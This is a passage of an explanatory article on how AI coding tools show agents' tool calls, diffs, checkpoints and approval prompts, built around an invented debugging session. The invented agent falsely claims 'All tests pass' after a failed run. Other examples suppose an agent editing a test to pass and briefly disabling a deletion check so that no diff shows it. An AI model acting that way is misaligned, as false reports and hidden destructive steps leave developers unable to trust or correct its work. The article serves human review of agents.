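Compact mode shows detail during a step and a short line afterwards, as Claude Code does for file reads. The modes change only the display, whereas Claude Code's focus view also affects how the model writes its summaries.

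Several other settings affect what appears in the panel. The defaults below come from Microsoft's undated *AI settings reference*, so some may have changed since the menu was added.

| Setting | Default | Effect of the default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `chat.agent.thinking.collapsedTools` | `always` | Groups tool calls in collapsible sections |
| `chat.agent.thinkingStyle` | `fixedScrolling` | Shows the model's thinking in a scrolling panel of fixed height |
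| `chat.tools.terminal.outputLocation` | `chat` | Puts command output in the chat, not in the terminal panel |
| `chat.subagents.useRichRendering` | `true` | Opens each subagent in its own editor, so its full activity is not in the main chat |
| `chat.checkpoints.showFileChanges` | `false` | Leaves out the summary of changed files after each request |

Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) also listed a setting called `chat.tools.autoExpandFailures`. The name suggests an exception for errors like the one in Qwen Code, but it is similarly unclear how the setting treats failed test runs.

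Cursor's chat was similar in January 2026, when a finished file read shrank to the single word "Read". The editor has since been renamed, and instructions for "Grok Build" from before the change may describe a different program with a different display. On 14 August, Cursor listed Grok Build and Cursor as separate products in a statement reprinted by the news site tbreak. In September, xAI described Grok Build as a harness with a fullscreen interface for the terminal.

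### Can the developer watch a command run?

How VS Code shows commands depends on the session's harness, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* (as of late 2026). The Copilot harness, now the default, runs commands with a built-in shell tool, and the developer reviews the results in the chat. The older Local harness runs commands in VS Code's integrated terminal, the panel where developers type their own. Its chat lists each command with a Show Output control, which expands the output in place, and a Show Terminal control, which opens the terminal.

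A live terminal is one of the obvious advantages of an editor, but Microsoft is phasing out the Local harness, which uses it by default. *Visual Studio Code 1.149*, dated 2 December 2026, includes a notice that the harness will be removed in February 2027. Some other configurations can still use the integrated terminal.

According to Bitovi's training guide *Using the Terminal*, Copilot runs commands in hidden integrated terminals, and VS Code shows how many there are at the bottom of the terminal panel. Clicking the number opens them. The developer can then type in the same terminal, and Copilot can see the result. In its April 2026 notes, GitHub (2026) added that agents can read and write to any open terminal, so one terminal's history may contain commands from both the developer and the agent.

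VS Code closes a background terminal when its command finishes, unless the developer has opened it. The output stays in the chat.

Time limits can cause bigger problems. An agent using the integrated terminal can set a time limit for a command, and when the time is up, it stops waiting and takes whatever output has arrived. If call 8 in the invented session had reached its limit before the failing test, the tool result would have contained only passing tests. The terminal would have shown the failure a moment later, but the agent might not have read the output again.

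The model can also receive less output than the developer sees. In its notes for May 2026, GitHub (2026) described an expanded feature that saves tokens by compressing the output of tests, builds and package managers before it reaches the model. According to Microsoft's settings page, the feature is a preview, is off by default, and removes text such as installation progress and unchanged parts of diffs. Most of that text is unimportant, but a developer who wonders why the agent missed a warning can't assume that the model received the same output.

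Kilo Code, an open-source editor extension, streams a command's output while the command runs and, by default, stops waiting after two minutes, according to Kilo's *Terminal Shell Integration*.

Some users of Google's Antigravity had trouble viewing terminals that the agent was running in the background. In the forum thread *How to view a terminal running in the background?*, one person could see that the agent was running MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, but couldn't follow its progress. Another had to keep finding the place in the chat where the agent had started the task, and pointed out that Copilot in VS Code makes these terminals accessible.

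How much of a command's output the editor can show depends on which program runs the command. Agent Client Protocol's *Terminals* describes a standard way for an agent to ask the editor to run a command, with output that streams in real time, so the editor can show it live. If the harness runs the command itself, the editor can show only what the harness passes on.

### What else the editor window offers

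An editor can connect a step in the chat to the code it changed. In VS Code, a developer can select a changed file in the agent's response and see its diff beside the conversation, according to Microsoft's *Use the Chat view* (as of late 2026). Controls for keeping or undoing an edit appear in the file at the changed lines. A terminal agent can also print a diff, but the developer usually has to open the file in another program to see the surrounding code or find where else the project uses a function.

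The sessions list can also stay visible next to the conversation. Since August 2026, VS Code's separate window for agents has offered more ways to move between a prompt and the file changes that followed it (GitHub, 2026). This helps in long sessions, where developers often need to know which request led to a particular change.

Developers who use a screen reader can open a chat response in the Accessible View, a text version they can navigate with the keyboard. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) made the terminal's version keep the cursor in place while new output arrives, so they can go through a test failure at their own pace. They still have to listen to all of a long output, which was the problem in the Claude Code dispute.

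Microsoft's *Manage agent sessions in VS Code* describes an experimental command, `/code`, that moves a Copilot CLI conversation and its history into the editor's chat. A developer who finds a long session hard to follow in the terminal can continue it in the editor.

### The invented session in VS Code

Suppose the developer runs the invented session in VS Code 1.145 with the Copilot harness and default settings, and has already allowed the shell commands.

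Calls 1 to 6, the searches and file reads, appear briefly and then collapse. Call 7 edits `src/dates.py` through the edit tool, so VS Code adds the file to the *working set*, a list of edits for the developer to review, shown above the chat input.

Call 8 runs all the tests, and one fails. The result may be visible for a moment, but "1 failed, 211 passed" probably ends up under a summary row, because the description of Compact mode includes no exception for failures. The agent edits `src/dates.py` again in call 9.

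In call 10, the formatter rewrites three more files. The working set doesn't change, because it includes only edits made through the agent's edit tools, not changes made by terminal commands. Microsoft states this in its notes for version 1.144, from 28 October, and tells developers in its chat guide to review other changed files separately.

After calls 11 and 12, the agent writes "All tests pass". The developer sees that message, some collapsed rows and one changed file with a sensible fix. The developer has to expand the right row to see anything that contradicts the message.

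The developer can find out in the same window, because VS Code's source control view, which uses Git, lists four changed files instead of one. The difference between the two lists means that something other than the edit tool changed three files. The developer can then look for a shell command and find `black src`.

For the tests, reading the agent's steps isn't even the best check. The developer can run all 212 tests in the same window, which settles whether they pass now. Expanding calls 8 and 11 would show only that the agent had no basis for saying so. (The second fact still matters for deciding how far to trust the agent's next report.)

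### Exact arguments and results in the debug views

Expanding a tool summary in the chat shows the call and its output. Microsoft's *Debug chat interactions* (as of late 2026) describes two debug views in VS Code that give more detail.

The Agent Debug Logs panel, still a preview, lists a session's events in order, each with its time, type and a short summary. When the developer selects a tool call, the panel shows its exact input and output, according to Microsoft's *Debugging agent work*. The developer can filter the list for errors or tool calls, group it by subagent, and export the session as a file.

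For each request to the model, the Chat Debug view shows the system prompt, the developer's prompt, the attached files, the model's response, and the inputs and outputs of any tools. A developer can use it to check, for example, whether the model ever received the project's rule about running the full test suite.

VS Code's logs panel shows only events that happen after the developer turns on an experimental setting. Most people suspect a problem only after a session has gone wrong, when it is too late to capture what happened. Without the setting on, they can still expand the rows in the chat, but they don't have the panel's filters and grouping, which are most useful in a session with hundreds of calls.

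Developers can also type `/troubleshoot` followed by a question, and a model answers from the captured events. As with `/btw` in Claude Code, developers should check the answer against the events.

GitHub describes a similar Agent Debug Panel for JetBrains editors, which is in public preview and shows a chronological log of what happened in a Copilot CLI session. The name "debug" may put off some people who would benefit from these views, because a developer who only wants to know which tests ran may not think of that as debugging.

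### When the conversation becomes a row in a list

All of this applies when the developer is looking at one conversation. Editor products are increasingly designed for running several agents at once, with a list of sessions as the main screen.

Microsoft's *Use the Agents window* (as of late 2026) describes a separate VS Code window for agent sessions. A sidebar lists the sessions with their status and change statistics, and the developer selects one to see its conversation. Antigravity's equivalent is the Agent Manager. AI Engineer's account of a 2025 conference talk about Antigravity describes the Agent Manager as one window that lets the developer "step back from individual diffs" and look at the delegated work.

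In such a list, the invented session would appear as a single row for a finished task with a few changed lines. To find the failed test run, the developer would have to open the session, expand the right group of calls and read the output. The chief technology officer who wanted to see the first few file names for three seconds would have to open every session at the right moment.

The list clearly shows which agents are waiting. In November 2026, Microsoft released *Visual Studio Code 1.147*, which improved an experimental Inbox mode that groups sessions by what needs the developer's attention. It also marked sessions that need input more clearly. This helps developers avoid leaving an agent idle for an hour over an unanswered question. But a session that ends with a false "All tests pass" isn't waiting for an answer, and its status in the list gives the developer no reason to doubt the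 claim. Microsoft warns in its guide that a completed response doesn't prove the task was done correctly.

Running agents in parallel also makes it harder to tell which agent did what:

- Two sessions in the same folder can edit the same files. A list of uncommitted changes then mixes the work of both, unless the developer has given each session a *worktree*, a separate copy of the project's files managed by Git.
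- An agent can start further sessions of its own and read recent messages from other conversations. The reason for a change may therefore be in a session that the developer never started.
- VS Code hides the runs of automations, which are scheduled or triggered agent tasks, from the session lists by default. A filter brings them back.

Developers can also more easily make mistakes when checking the result. The window's terminal runs commands in the active session's folder, so a developer with the wrong session selected may run the tests on another agent's copy of the code. Microsoft tells developers to confirm the active session before they run anything. The window's Commit action also skips the project's commit hooks, the checks Git would otherwise run before saving a commit. A team that relies on a hook to run its tests would have to run them another way.

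A list of parallel sessions is a reasonable way to divide attention, since a developer with six independent tasks can't watch six streams of tool calls. But the list replaces each session's steps with a status, and a developer who wants to judge the work needs a level of detail between a status and the full stream.

### Antigravity's artifacts

Agents in Google's Antigravity create *artifacts*, which developers can inspect without going through the detailed log. According to Real Python's *Google Antigravity*, these include implementation plans, walkthroughs of finished work, screenshots, code diffs and browser recordings. They also include task lists, according to OpenReplay.

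Antigravity also reports its actions and tool use as it works. But Google considers artifacts "easier for users to verify" than full lists of those actions, as quoted in Briefly's *Google Antigravity is an 'agent-first' coding tool built for Gemini 3*. This doesn't by itself imply that artifacts are more accurate.

There is a good case for showing screenshots and recordings, because a list of tool calls describes a process and the developer usually cares about the result. If an agent builds a login form, the list may contain sixty successful edits and commands without revealing that the button is off the edge of the screen. A twenty-second recording of the agent filling in the form shows this immediately. Hardly anyone will read a session with 1,438 calls, so in practice a complete list may give less information than three well-chosen screenshots.

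Developers can also read a plan before the agent does the work. If the agent planned to change `src/billing/dates.py` and that was the wrong folder, the developer would notice earlier from the plan than from a list of file reads. ZenML, which makes tools for running AI systems, also argues that artifacts are easier to interpret than the model's raw reasoning, and that agents can use them to communicate with each other.

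The main objection follows from ZenML's own definition, in which an artifact is "something that the agent generates". If the question is whether to believe the agent, then evidence that the agent wrote or selected is weaker than a record that the harness made automatically. How much weaker depends on the kind of artifact:

| Artifact | Where the content comes from | What the agent controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
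| Task list, plan or walkthrough | The model's text | Everything in it |
| Screenshot or recording | The running program | What to capture, and when |
| Code diff | A comparison of two versions of the files | Possibly which changes to include |

A walkthrough is therefore close to a longer final summary. In the invented session, it might explain the date bug clearly, describe the fix and end with the false claim "All tests pass", which better formatting would make more convincing. A task list with a tick next to "Run the tests" would be even worse, because the agent did run the tests twice, but the tick wouldn't show that the only full run failed.

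Screenshots are harder to get wrong but can still mislead. A screenshot of the terminal after call 11 would correctly show "18 passed", but not that those tests were only part of the suite. Even without any intent to deceive, agents naturally take screenshots when something works, so failed attempts tend to be missing.

Google's argument is strongest for software with a visible result and weakest for claims about process, such as which tests ran or whether the agent read a file before changing it. Developers need the tool calls to check those claims. An artifact could make the calls easier to find, for instance if each statement in a walkthrough linked to the command and output behind it. Developers could then also easily see which statements had no link.

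VS Code has also moved towards artifacts. Version 1.147 lets agents put charts, tables, metrics and badges into a response, though both relevant settings are off by default. For some of these, the agent supplies the data and VS Code draws the visual in the developer's colour theme. An agent could report "212 passed" in a badge that looks like part of the editor. The developer can open the badge's markup with Show Source, but the markup only shows how the agent described the badge, not whether the number came from a test run.

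## How are code changes shown, and what does a diff leave out?

An agent chooses what goes into a walkthrough or a badge, but it has much less influence on a diff, which Git or similar code computes. If the agent in the invented session fixes the date bug by changing one word, the diff could look like this:

```diff
 def parse_date(text):
-    return parse(text, day_first=False)
+    return parse(text, day_first=True)
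```

The minus sign marks a line only in the old version, and the plus sign marks a line only in the new one. The first line is the same in both and helps the reader locate the change. Git compares whole lines, so this one-word change counts as one line removed and one added. Neighbouring changes form a block called a *hunk*.

A reader also needs to know which two versions the diff compares. Coding agent products measure changes from different starting points, so two lists of changed files can differ for the same work.

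### Where the comparison starts

Suppose call 7 changes `False` to `None`, which makes the parser guess the order of day and month. The test still fails, and call 9 changes `None` to `True`. Suppose also that the developer committed a change to `src/cli.py` on the same branch the day before, and rewords a line of `README.md` just after call 12.

| Comparison | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| The edit in call 7 | `False` becomes `None` |
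| The edit in call 9 | `None` becomes `True` |
| The files now and when the agent's turn began | `False` becomes `True`, the new layout of three files, and the `README.md` line |
| The files now and at the last commit | The same, in this case |
| The files now and on the main branch | All of that, plus the change to `src/cli.py` |

A diff against the start of the turn matches a diff against the last commit only because the developer began with no uncommitted changes and nobody has committed since. If the agent had committed its work at the end, a developer who ran `git diff` would see only the `README.md` line.

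Claude Code has a view for each of these comparisons. Edits appear as steps in the conversation, and the `/diff` command opens a panel beside it. According to Anthropic, as of 25 November 2026, a keyboard shortcut switches the panel between this session's changes, all uncommitted changes, and everything since the branch split from the default branch. Developers can also use a menu in the panel to view each turn's edits, labelled T1, T2 and so on.

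The panel requires the fullscreen display, a Git repository and a terminal at least 110 columns wide. In a terminal of 144 columns or more, it opens automatically when Claude starts editing, unless the developer has closed it before. In the classic display, `/diff` instead opens a dialog above the prompt. This dialog normally compares the files with the last commit.

The review pane in Codex's desktop app had three similar choices as of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Review*. It starts with uncommitted changes and can switch to the whole branch or the last turn. *Codex CLI v0.129 Session Workflow Upgrades*, a May 2026 blog post, describes a `/diff` command for the terminal that takes the developer's branches into account.

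The Keep and Undo buttons in VS Code and Cursor add another starting point for the diff. In VS Code, an edit stays in the list of pending changes until the developer clicks one of them. Each click on Keep moves the starting point, so the list shows what has changed since the developer last accepted an edit. Someone who keeps the edit from call 7 and then looks at call 9 sees `None` become `True`, although the last commit contains neither.

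Developers usually view a cloud agent's changes on the pull request page, which compares the agent's branch with the branch it would merge into. The page includes the agent's commits from every turn.

After sending a correction, a developer often wants to see only the changes from the last turn. If the first request changed 30 files and the second asked for a better error message, the developer wants to check that the second request changed only the message. Qoder, another agent product, says it has a menu for choosing between the changes from the whole task, those from the last turn and all uncommitted changes. Antigravity's original editor had a last-turn view, but a user of version 2.0 complained in *Easy way to see "diff" of the last turn in Antigravity 2.0* that the review view showed only the differences for the entire chat.

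### Which lists include the formatter's changes?

Call 10 rewrote three files through the shell, without using the edit tool. A product will leave them out of its list of changes if it builds the list from the agent's edit calls instead of comparing the files themselves.

Claude Code does both. The turn views come from Claude's edits, so T1 contains only `src/dates.py`. The Current view comes from Git and contains all four files. Anthropic says that changes made through shell commands appear only under Current. A developer who chooses T1 to see what Claude did in that turn therefore misses those changes, and nothing in the label shows that they are left out.

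| View | The formatter's three files | The developer's `README.md` line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, turn view | No | No |
| Claude Code, Current | Yes | Yes |
| Codex app, uncommitted changes | Yes | Yes |
| VS Code, pending edits | No | No |
| VS Code, Source Control | Yes | Yes |
| Pull request page | Yes, if the agent committed them | Only if somebody committed it to the branch |

OpenAI says the review pane shows the state of the Git repository, including the developer's own changes. Edits made by a formatter therefore appear under "uncommitted changes". OpenAI doesn't say in its guide whether the "last turn" option includes files changed through the shell.

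Edit calls identify the agent as the author of a change but miss changes made through the shell. Comparing files catches those changes but also includes any the developer made at the same time. The comparison is safer for finding unexpected changes, because most developers can recognise their own README edit but can't spot a changed file that is missing from the list.

Lists based on edits can also be wrong. *Chat review UI omits some Agent-edited files*, by SimonDucak, reports that the agent in Cursor 3.13 edited five files but the review list showed four. The user missed the fifth and almost opened an incomplete pull request. Cursor replied that this was a known class of bugs. The list contains the changes that the review interface is currently tracking, and a new edit doesn't always register if the file still has an unreviewed change from an earlier turn.

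The bug is therefore most likely to affect developers who let changes pile up, and they probably depend on the list most. Cursor's workaround was to keep, undo or commit all pending changes before sending the next request. SimonDucak now checks `git status`, which lists changed files, after every run.

Some tools try to record authorship separately from the diff. According to its developer, Entire stores information about agent sessions in the project's repository and has a command that shows how much of a change came from the agent and how much from a person.

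### Do Keep and Undo control what the agent writes?

In VS Code, as of 22 November 2026, an agent's edit is already on disk before the developer clicks Keep, although the button's name suggests that the edit is waiting for permission. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that tests use the changed files before anyone has reviewed them, and that Keep only clears the "pending" mark. It doesn't commit the edit or *stage* it, which in Git means selecting a change for the next commit. Staging a file, however, counts as keeping its edits.

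Microsoft's undated tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* says the opposite, that edits are not saved until the user accepts them. The reference guide is almost certainly right about the current product, because an agent that edits a file and immediately runs the tests, as in calls 9 and 11, needs the new text on disk. A reader who believes the tutorial might run the tests before clicking Keep and think the result is for the old code.

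The buttons are still useful for reviewing. In the tutorial's example, an agent makes ten changes to a file, nine of them correct, and the developer undoes only the tenth. The other nine may depend on the one undone, so the developer should run the tests again afterwards. Codex's review pane similarly lets the developer use Git to stage or revert the whole diff, a file or a single hunk.

Cursor's agent also applies edits before the developer reviews them. According to a reply to Akrm_Al-Hakimi in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, Cursor then marks the edits in red and green for the developer to accept or reject. The user had expected the Auto-Run setting to control this, but it covers only terminal commands and calls to outside services.

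Cursor can also apply changes without review controls, which happens when a setting called Inline Diffs is off, according to *How to disable auto-keep*. The pop-up that offers this mode labels it "Auto Keep", so people looked for a setting with that name and didn't find one. *Cursor 3.5.17 removed Keep/Undo and applies Agent changes directly*, about a version built on 20 May 2026, attributes the missing buttons to an update. The user had searched the settings page inherited from VS Code, but the setting was on Cursor's own settings page.

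VS Code's controls also depend on the harness. Sessions on the Claude or Codex harness, and those in the separate window for agent sessions, have no pending edits to keep or undo. The developer instead compares saved changes in diffs. A developer who wants to approve or reject an edit before the agent writes it to a file needs an approval prompt, which VS Code can require for chosen files.

### What does going back to a checkpoint undo?

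Undoing edits one by one is slow if the whole approach was wrong, so most products save *checkpoints*, earlier copies of files that the developer can restore. Shell commands cause a bigger problem for checkpoints than for a list of changes, because a restore can leave the project in a mixture of old and new states.

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every prompt and keeps file copies for the latest 100 checkpoints, according to Anthropic. The `/rewind` command can restore the code, the conversation or both. The code restore covers only files that Claude changed with its edit tools. After a restore in the invented session, `src/dates.py` has its old text again, but the three reformatted files keep their new layout.

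There is an exception, according to an Anthropic guide for people who build on Claude Code. A restore can also undo a shell command's change to a file if an edit tool had modified the same file. This happens because Claude Code puts back the saved copy of the whole file, which removes every later change, whoever made it. If the developer had since corrected a comment in `src/dates.py`, that correction would presumably disappear too.

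Amazon's editor agent Kiro works in much the same way. Its documentation warns that if a developer edits a file by hand or runs a formatter on it after Kiro has saved a copy, going back to that copy loses those changes. Kiro also doesn't track changes that the agent makes through shell commands. Kiro's *Never lose your way* recommends version control for anyone who edits the code while the agent is working.

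Copilot CLI, by contrast, records the state of the whole workspace before it starts on a prompt. According to GitHub, going back to that state reverts every change made since, including file changes made by shell commands and the developer's own edits. It also deletes all new files in the workspace, even those Git wasn't tracking.

The table applies these rules to the invented session. Apart from Microsoft's, the guides behind it are undated.

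| Product | The fix in `src/dates.py` | The three reformatted files | The developer's `README.md` line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Undone | Stay reformatted | Stays |
| Kiro | Undone | Stay reformatted | Stays |
| VS Code checkpoint | Undone | Probably stay reformatted | Probably stays |
| Copilot CLI | Undone | Undone | Lost |

The claim about VS Code is only probable because Microsoft doesn't describe a case like this one. Microsoft says that a checkpoint restores "affected workspace files" and doesn't reverse completed terminal commands. In its November 2025 documentation, Cursor says only that checkpoints track the agent's changes and not manual edits, so it's unclear whether a formatter's changes count as the agent's when the agent ran the formatter.

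Claude Code's restore undoes too little in this case, while Copilot CLI's rewind undoes too much. Undoing too little is usually less serious, because the developer can find the leftover changes with `git diff` and revert them. Copilot CLI's rewind is permanent, so it is sensible for developers to commit or copy their own work before using it. It also removes the session history after the chosen point, which they might want to use to find out what went wrong.

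A third design allows more precise restores. Salesforce's *Checkpoints* describes a coding agent that saves a checkpoint in a separate hidden Git repository after each tool use, including commands. In the invented session, the developer could go back to the state after call 9. That would remove the formatter's changes and keep the date fix, since calls 11 and 12 changed no files. Such a product could also compare consecutive checkpoints to show what each shell command changed, although edits the developer made while a command ran would still be mixed in.

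Restores have other gaps:

- Claude Code usually doesn't restore edits made by subagents.
- If the agent made all its changes through the shell, Claude Code's menu doesn't offer to restore code at all.
- Claude Code deletes a session's file copies about 30 days after it last saved one, unless the developer changes the setting.
- The user who wrote *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* found that undoing a request in Cursor 2.5 to 2.7 removed the message from the chat but left the agent's changes in the files.

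The failure in Cursor is particularly misleading, because the conversation no longer contains the request that explains the changed code.

### What a net diff leaves out

A diff between the start and the end of the work is a *net* diff. It compares only those two versions, so it omits anything that left no difference between them.

In the invented session, the diff doesn't show the attempt with `None`. That matters little here, but for a difficult bug, failed attempts can be the most useful information for a reviewer, because they show which explanations the agent has already ruled out.

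A net diff also leaves out edits that the agent later reversed, some of which have lasting effects. For example, an agent might turn off a check that prevents scripts from deleting customer records, run a script that deletes some, and turn the check back on. The two edits cancel out, so the net diff is empty even though the records are gone.

File reads and test runs are missing as well, so a correct-looking change gives no evidence that anyone has executed it.

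A diff can leave out files that changed. Plain `git diff` omits untracked files (new files that nobody has added to Git yet) and files that the project tells Git to ignore, which often include `.env` and its passwords. Claude Code's `/diff` doesn't show edits inside a *submodule*, a separate repository nested in the project. Microsoft advises developers to check for untracked files as well as changed ones.

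The largest gap in a diff is that it omits effects outside the project's files. If the agent installs a missing package to make a test pass, the diff contains the fix but not the installation, unless the agent also added the package to the project's list of requirements. Without that entry, a colleague who merges the change may get an error that the developer never saw. The diff also omits rows written to a database, messages sent and services deployed.

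Checkpoints mostly share this gap. Microsoft tells developers to use the outside service's own recovery tools for deployments, issues and databases. Replit is a partial exception because it hosts the applications its agent builds and runs their databases. According to Replit, a developer who goes back to an earlier checkpoint can choose to restore the database too.

The session log contains many of the steps that a diff leaves out, but it records a command like `python clean_up.py` more reliably than the script's changes to a database.

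### How do products shorten a large diff?

The simplest summary of a diff is a count of lines added and removed. Claude Code shows these counts for each file. VS Code can show the totals in a small label above the chat input, and clicking the label opens all the changes.

Such counts measure how much text changed, not how important the change is. Suppose the formatter added 160 lines and removed 150 across three files. The list would show the date fix as +1 −1 and `src/api.py` perhaps as +80 −75. A reader who starts with the largest file sees spacing changes first and may be tired or bored before reaching the fix. Putting the formatting and the fix in separate commits would help more than a better summary, because the reader could then review the fix more carefully than the formatting.

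Products also hide files that their makers consider less important. Claude Code's panel leaves test files and generated files out of its list by default. A line shows how many files are hidden and expands when clicked. Hiding generated files is reasonable, since a program rewrites them and people seldom read them.

Leaving out test files is much harder to justify for an agent's work. The developer in the invented session asked for a failing test to pass. An agent could do that by editing the test to expect 4 March instead of 3 April. The panel would then list no changed source file for the fix, and the one line that reveals the mistake would be in a hidden file. The count line is a clue, but only if the developer knows why it matters.

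VS Code's window for agent sessions has a Mark as Reviewed button on each file, for diffs that take more than one sitting to review. The mark disappears if the developer or the agent changes the file again. This helps with a common review problem, where a follow-up request changes a file the developer has already checked.

The developer can also have a model read the diff. In Codex, the `/review` command can examine uncommitted changes, a single commit, or the difference from a base branch, and it comments next to the relevant lines. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex reviewed every pull request at OpenAI as of June 2026. A model that reads only the diff misses the same information a person would. It might notice that the new code mishandles an empty date, but it would have to run all 212 tests to find out whether they pass.

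VS Code offers a second opinion from a different model, called Rubber Duck, which can review plans, code and tests but can't edit files. The main agent may also call it without being asked. Either way, the harness summarises the criticism and determines how to act on it, so developers may have to look beyond the summary to see exactly what the second model objected to.

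## What does an approval prompt show before a command runs?

The diffs described so far mostly show changes the agent has already made. An approval prompt appears earlier, after the agent requests a tool call but before the harness runs it, so the developer can still refuse.

Call 10 of the invented session, `black src`, is a useful test case because this two-word command rewrites three files that the agent never opened.

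### The prompt for `black src`

Claude Code asks before running a command like this in Manual mode, which was the default for most users until August 2026. It also asks in `acceptEdits` mode, which automatically approves only file edits and a few simple file commands. As of late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Manual mode requires approval for edits and most shell commands, but not for reads and searches inside the project. The invented session would therefore produce up to five prompts: two for edits, two for test runs and one for the formatter. Claude Code runs the `git diff` in call 12 without asking because it only reads.

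Anthropic illustrates the prompt with the command `npm test`. With the same layout, the prompt for call 10 would look roughly like this (the description and the saved pattern are guesses):

| Part of the prompt | What the developer sees | Who or what writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell) | Claude Code |
| Description | "Format the source code" | The model |
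| Command | `black src` | The model |
| Reason | "This command requires approval" | Claude Code |
| Choices | Yes; Yes, and don't ask again for `black *`; Yes, and switch to auto mode; No | Claude Code, with a pattern based on the command |

The reason line shows that the command needs approval but not which rule or default requires it. The developer can look in `/permissions`, which lists every rule and the settings file it comes from.

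The example also doesn't show the folder the command will run in. Usually the developer knows it, but when several agents are working in separate copies of a project, `black src` could reformat the wrong copy and the prompt would look the same.

The description is part of the tool call, so the model writes it. In this case it is accurate but omits the fact that three more files will change. Prompt text can also be misleading, so even a developer who reads it carefully may approve something harmful.

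A person answering an approval prompt sees the agent's description first and the command second. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the model that automatically checks commands doesn't receive the agent's descriptions or messages, because the agent could use them to argue for a bad command.

Developers can attach a comment to their answer by pressing Tab on Yes or No. With Yes, Claude Code runs the command before passing on the comment, so if someone answers "Yes, but only format `dates.py`", the command reformats all the files before Claude receives the restriction. With No, Claude receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working, so No is the right answer for limiting what a command does. A No without a comment stops the turn.

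Codex CLI would probably run `black src` without showing an approval prompt. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses a *sandbox*, a restriction enforced by the operating system that typically limits the agent to the current project and turns off network access. With the usual settings, Codex shows a prompt only when the agent tries to do something outside those limits, such as downloading the formatter.

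OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, an undated third-party reading of the Codex source code, describes Codex's approval prompt. The prompt shows the command after a `$` sign, sometimes with a line above it that begins "Reason:". The developer can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, or refuse it and tell Codex what to do differently. The approval request also includes the command's working folder, but OpenOxide's description of the display mentions only the reason and the command.

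The reason shown in an approval prompt probably comes from the model, since the model generates the request to leave the sandbox. People can also supply an explanation. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a `justification` field for rules that make Codex request approval, and Codex may show the field's text in the prompt. A team could write "Deployments need a second person", which is more helpful than a statement that approval is required.

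Codex also adds a line such as "You approved codex to run …" to the conversation, so a developer can later check whether they approved a command.

Prompts for file edits can show the proposed diff before anything changes on disk. According to OpenOxide, Codex shows the developer each file's path and a summary of its changes.

Inside an editor, one program may draw the prompt while another runs the command. When OpenCode, an open-source agent, connects to an editor through the Agent Client Protocol, it sends the editor a request with three options (allow once, always allow, reject). The editor draws its own dialog, so it determines how much of the command is visible. Anthropic's VS Code extension has the same Manual and auto modes as the company's terminal program.

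### What does "don't ask again" allow later?

The second choice in both products saves a rule that covers more than the command on screen. In Claude Code, `*` stands for any text, including spaces. If the developer picks "don't ask again" for `pytest` at call 8 and Claude Code saves `pytest *`, then call 11, `pytest tests/test_dates.py`, runs without a prompt that would have shown the developer that the agent was testing a single file.

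| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a saved command rule matches | Usually a command pattern, such as `npm test *` | The first words of a command | A command pattern, such as `npm run *` |
| Where it applies | Usually the current repository | All of the user's projects | The running program |
| How long it lasts | Until someone removes it | Until someone removes it | Until a restart |

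Claude Code normally saves a command rule in a settings file at the root of the repository. Codex saves it in the user's home folder, according to OpenAI, so an approval given in a throwaway project also applies in the company's main one. An allow rule in Codex also lets the command run outside the sandbox, which is a broader permission than `black` needs.

When a developer chooses "Allow always", OpenCode adds a confirmation step that shows how long the permission lasts. It also applies the new rule to requests that are already waiting, so one answer can approve several calls. OpenOxide presents this as a convenience, but the developer may not have looked at the other calls.

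Claude Code treats file edits differently from commands. As of late 2026, approval for further edits lasts only until the session ends.

Without separate checks, approving a harmless command could also let a harmful one run if the two are joined with an operator such as `&&`. Claude Code splits the line and requires approval for every part that isn't read-only or already allowed. If the developer chooses "don't ask again" for `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, since `git status` doesn't need one. Codex also splits simple chains, but it treats a script with variables, wildcards or loops as a single command, so rules for the individual parts don't approve it.

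These precautions can make narrow rules frustrating. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes how a developer wrote more than 80 patterns for Claude Code and spent a week trying different spaces, colons and wildcards. Prompts still appeared for chained commands that changed folder, fetched the latest commits and listed a few of them. One possible cause is a separate check that triggers a prompt when a command enters another folder and then runs Git, because Git may run scripts stored there. The developer gave up on the patterns and allowed commands broadly instead.

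A rule also matches the text of a command, which may show little about its effects. For example, `pytest` runs whatever code the project's tests contain, and the agent can edit those tests. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can allow a destructive argument, such as an unexpected flag or the path of a script.

Claude Code's approval prompt offers lasting approval only if it can show everything that approval would permit. Otherwise, the developer can approve the action once or write a rule in `/permissions`. Codex similarly offers lasting approval only if the beginning of the command fits on one line.

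### Commands too long to read

Products can't sensibly collapse an approval prompt the way they collapse tool output, because a developer who saw only a summary row might not realise that the agent was waiting for an answer. Claude Code keeps prompts visible by drawing them in a separate layer, and Qwen Code does so by exempting them from its compact mode. According to Qwen, Qwen Code still shortens the prompt to three options in compact mode, whereas Claude Code always shows it in full.

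A command can be too long to read in full even if the prompt stays open. In Manual mode, Claude Code always asks for approval of commands longer than 10,000 characters because its analysis can't parse them. On a terminal 100 columns wide, such a command fills at least 100 rows, more than most windows show at once, so the developer is unlikely to read all of it. In Codex, the developer can press Ctrl+A to view the request on the full screen, according to OpenOxide.

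On 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed how developers approve commands that Claude Code has already blocked. Developers can now approve a call from the list of recently blocked calls only if they can read it in full. If the terminal is too short to show the whole call, they may have to enlarge the window first.

This is a sensible restriction, especially for calls that an automatic check has flagged as dangerous. But a developer can read a whole command and still not know what it will do. For example, `python clean_up.py` doesn't show which records will be deleted, because the relevant code is in another file. Showing the script in the prompt, or at least linking to it, would help more than a taller window.

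### What does the developer see when nobody asks?

Most commands now run without a prompt. In Codex, the sandbox accounts for most of the reduction in prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual approval mode.

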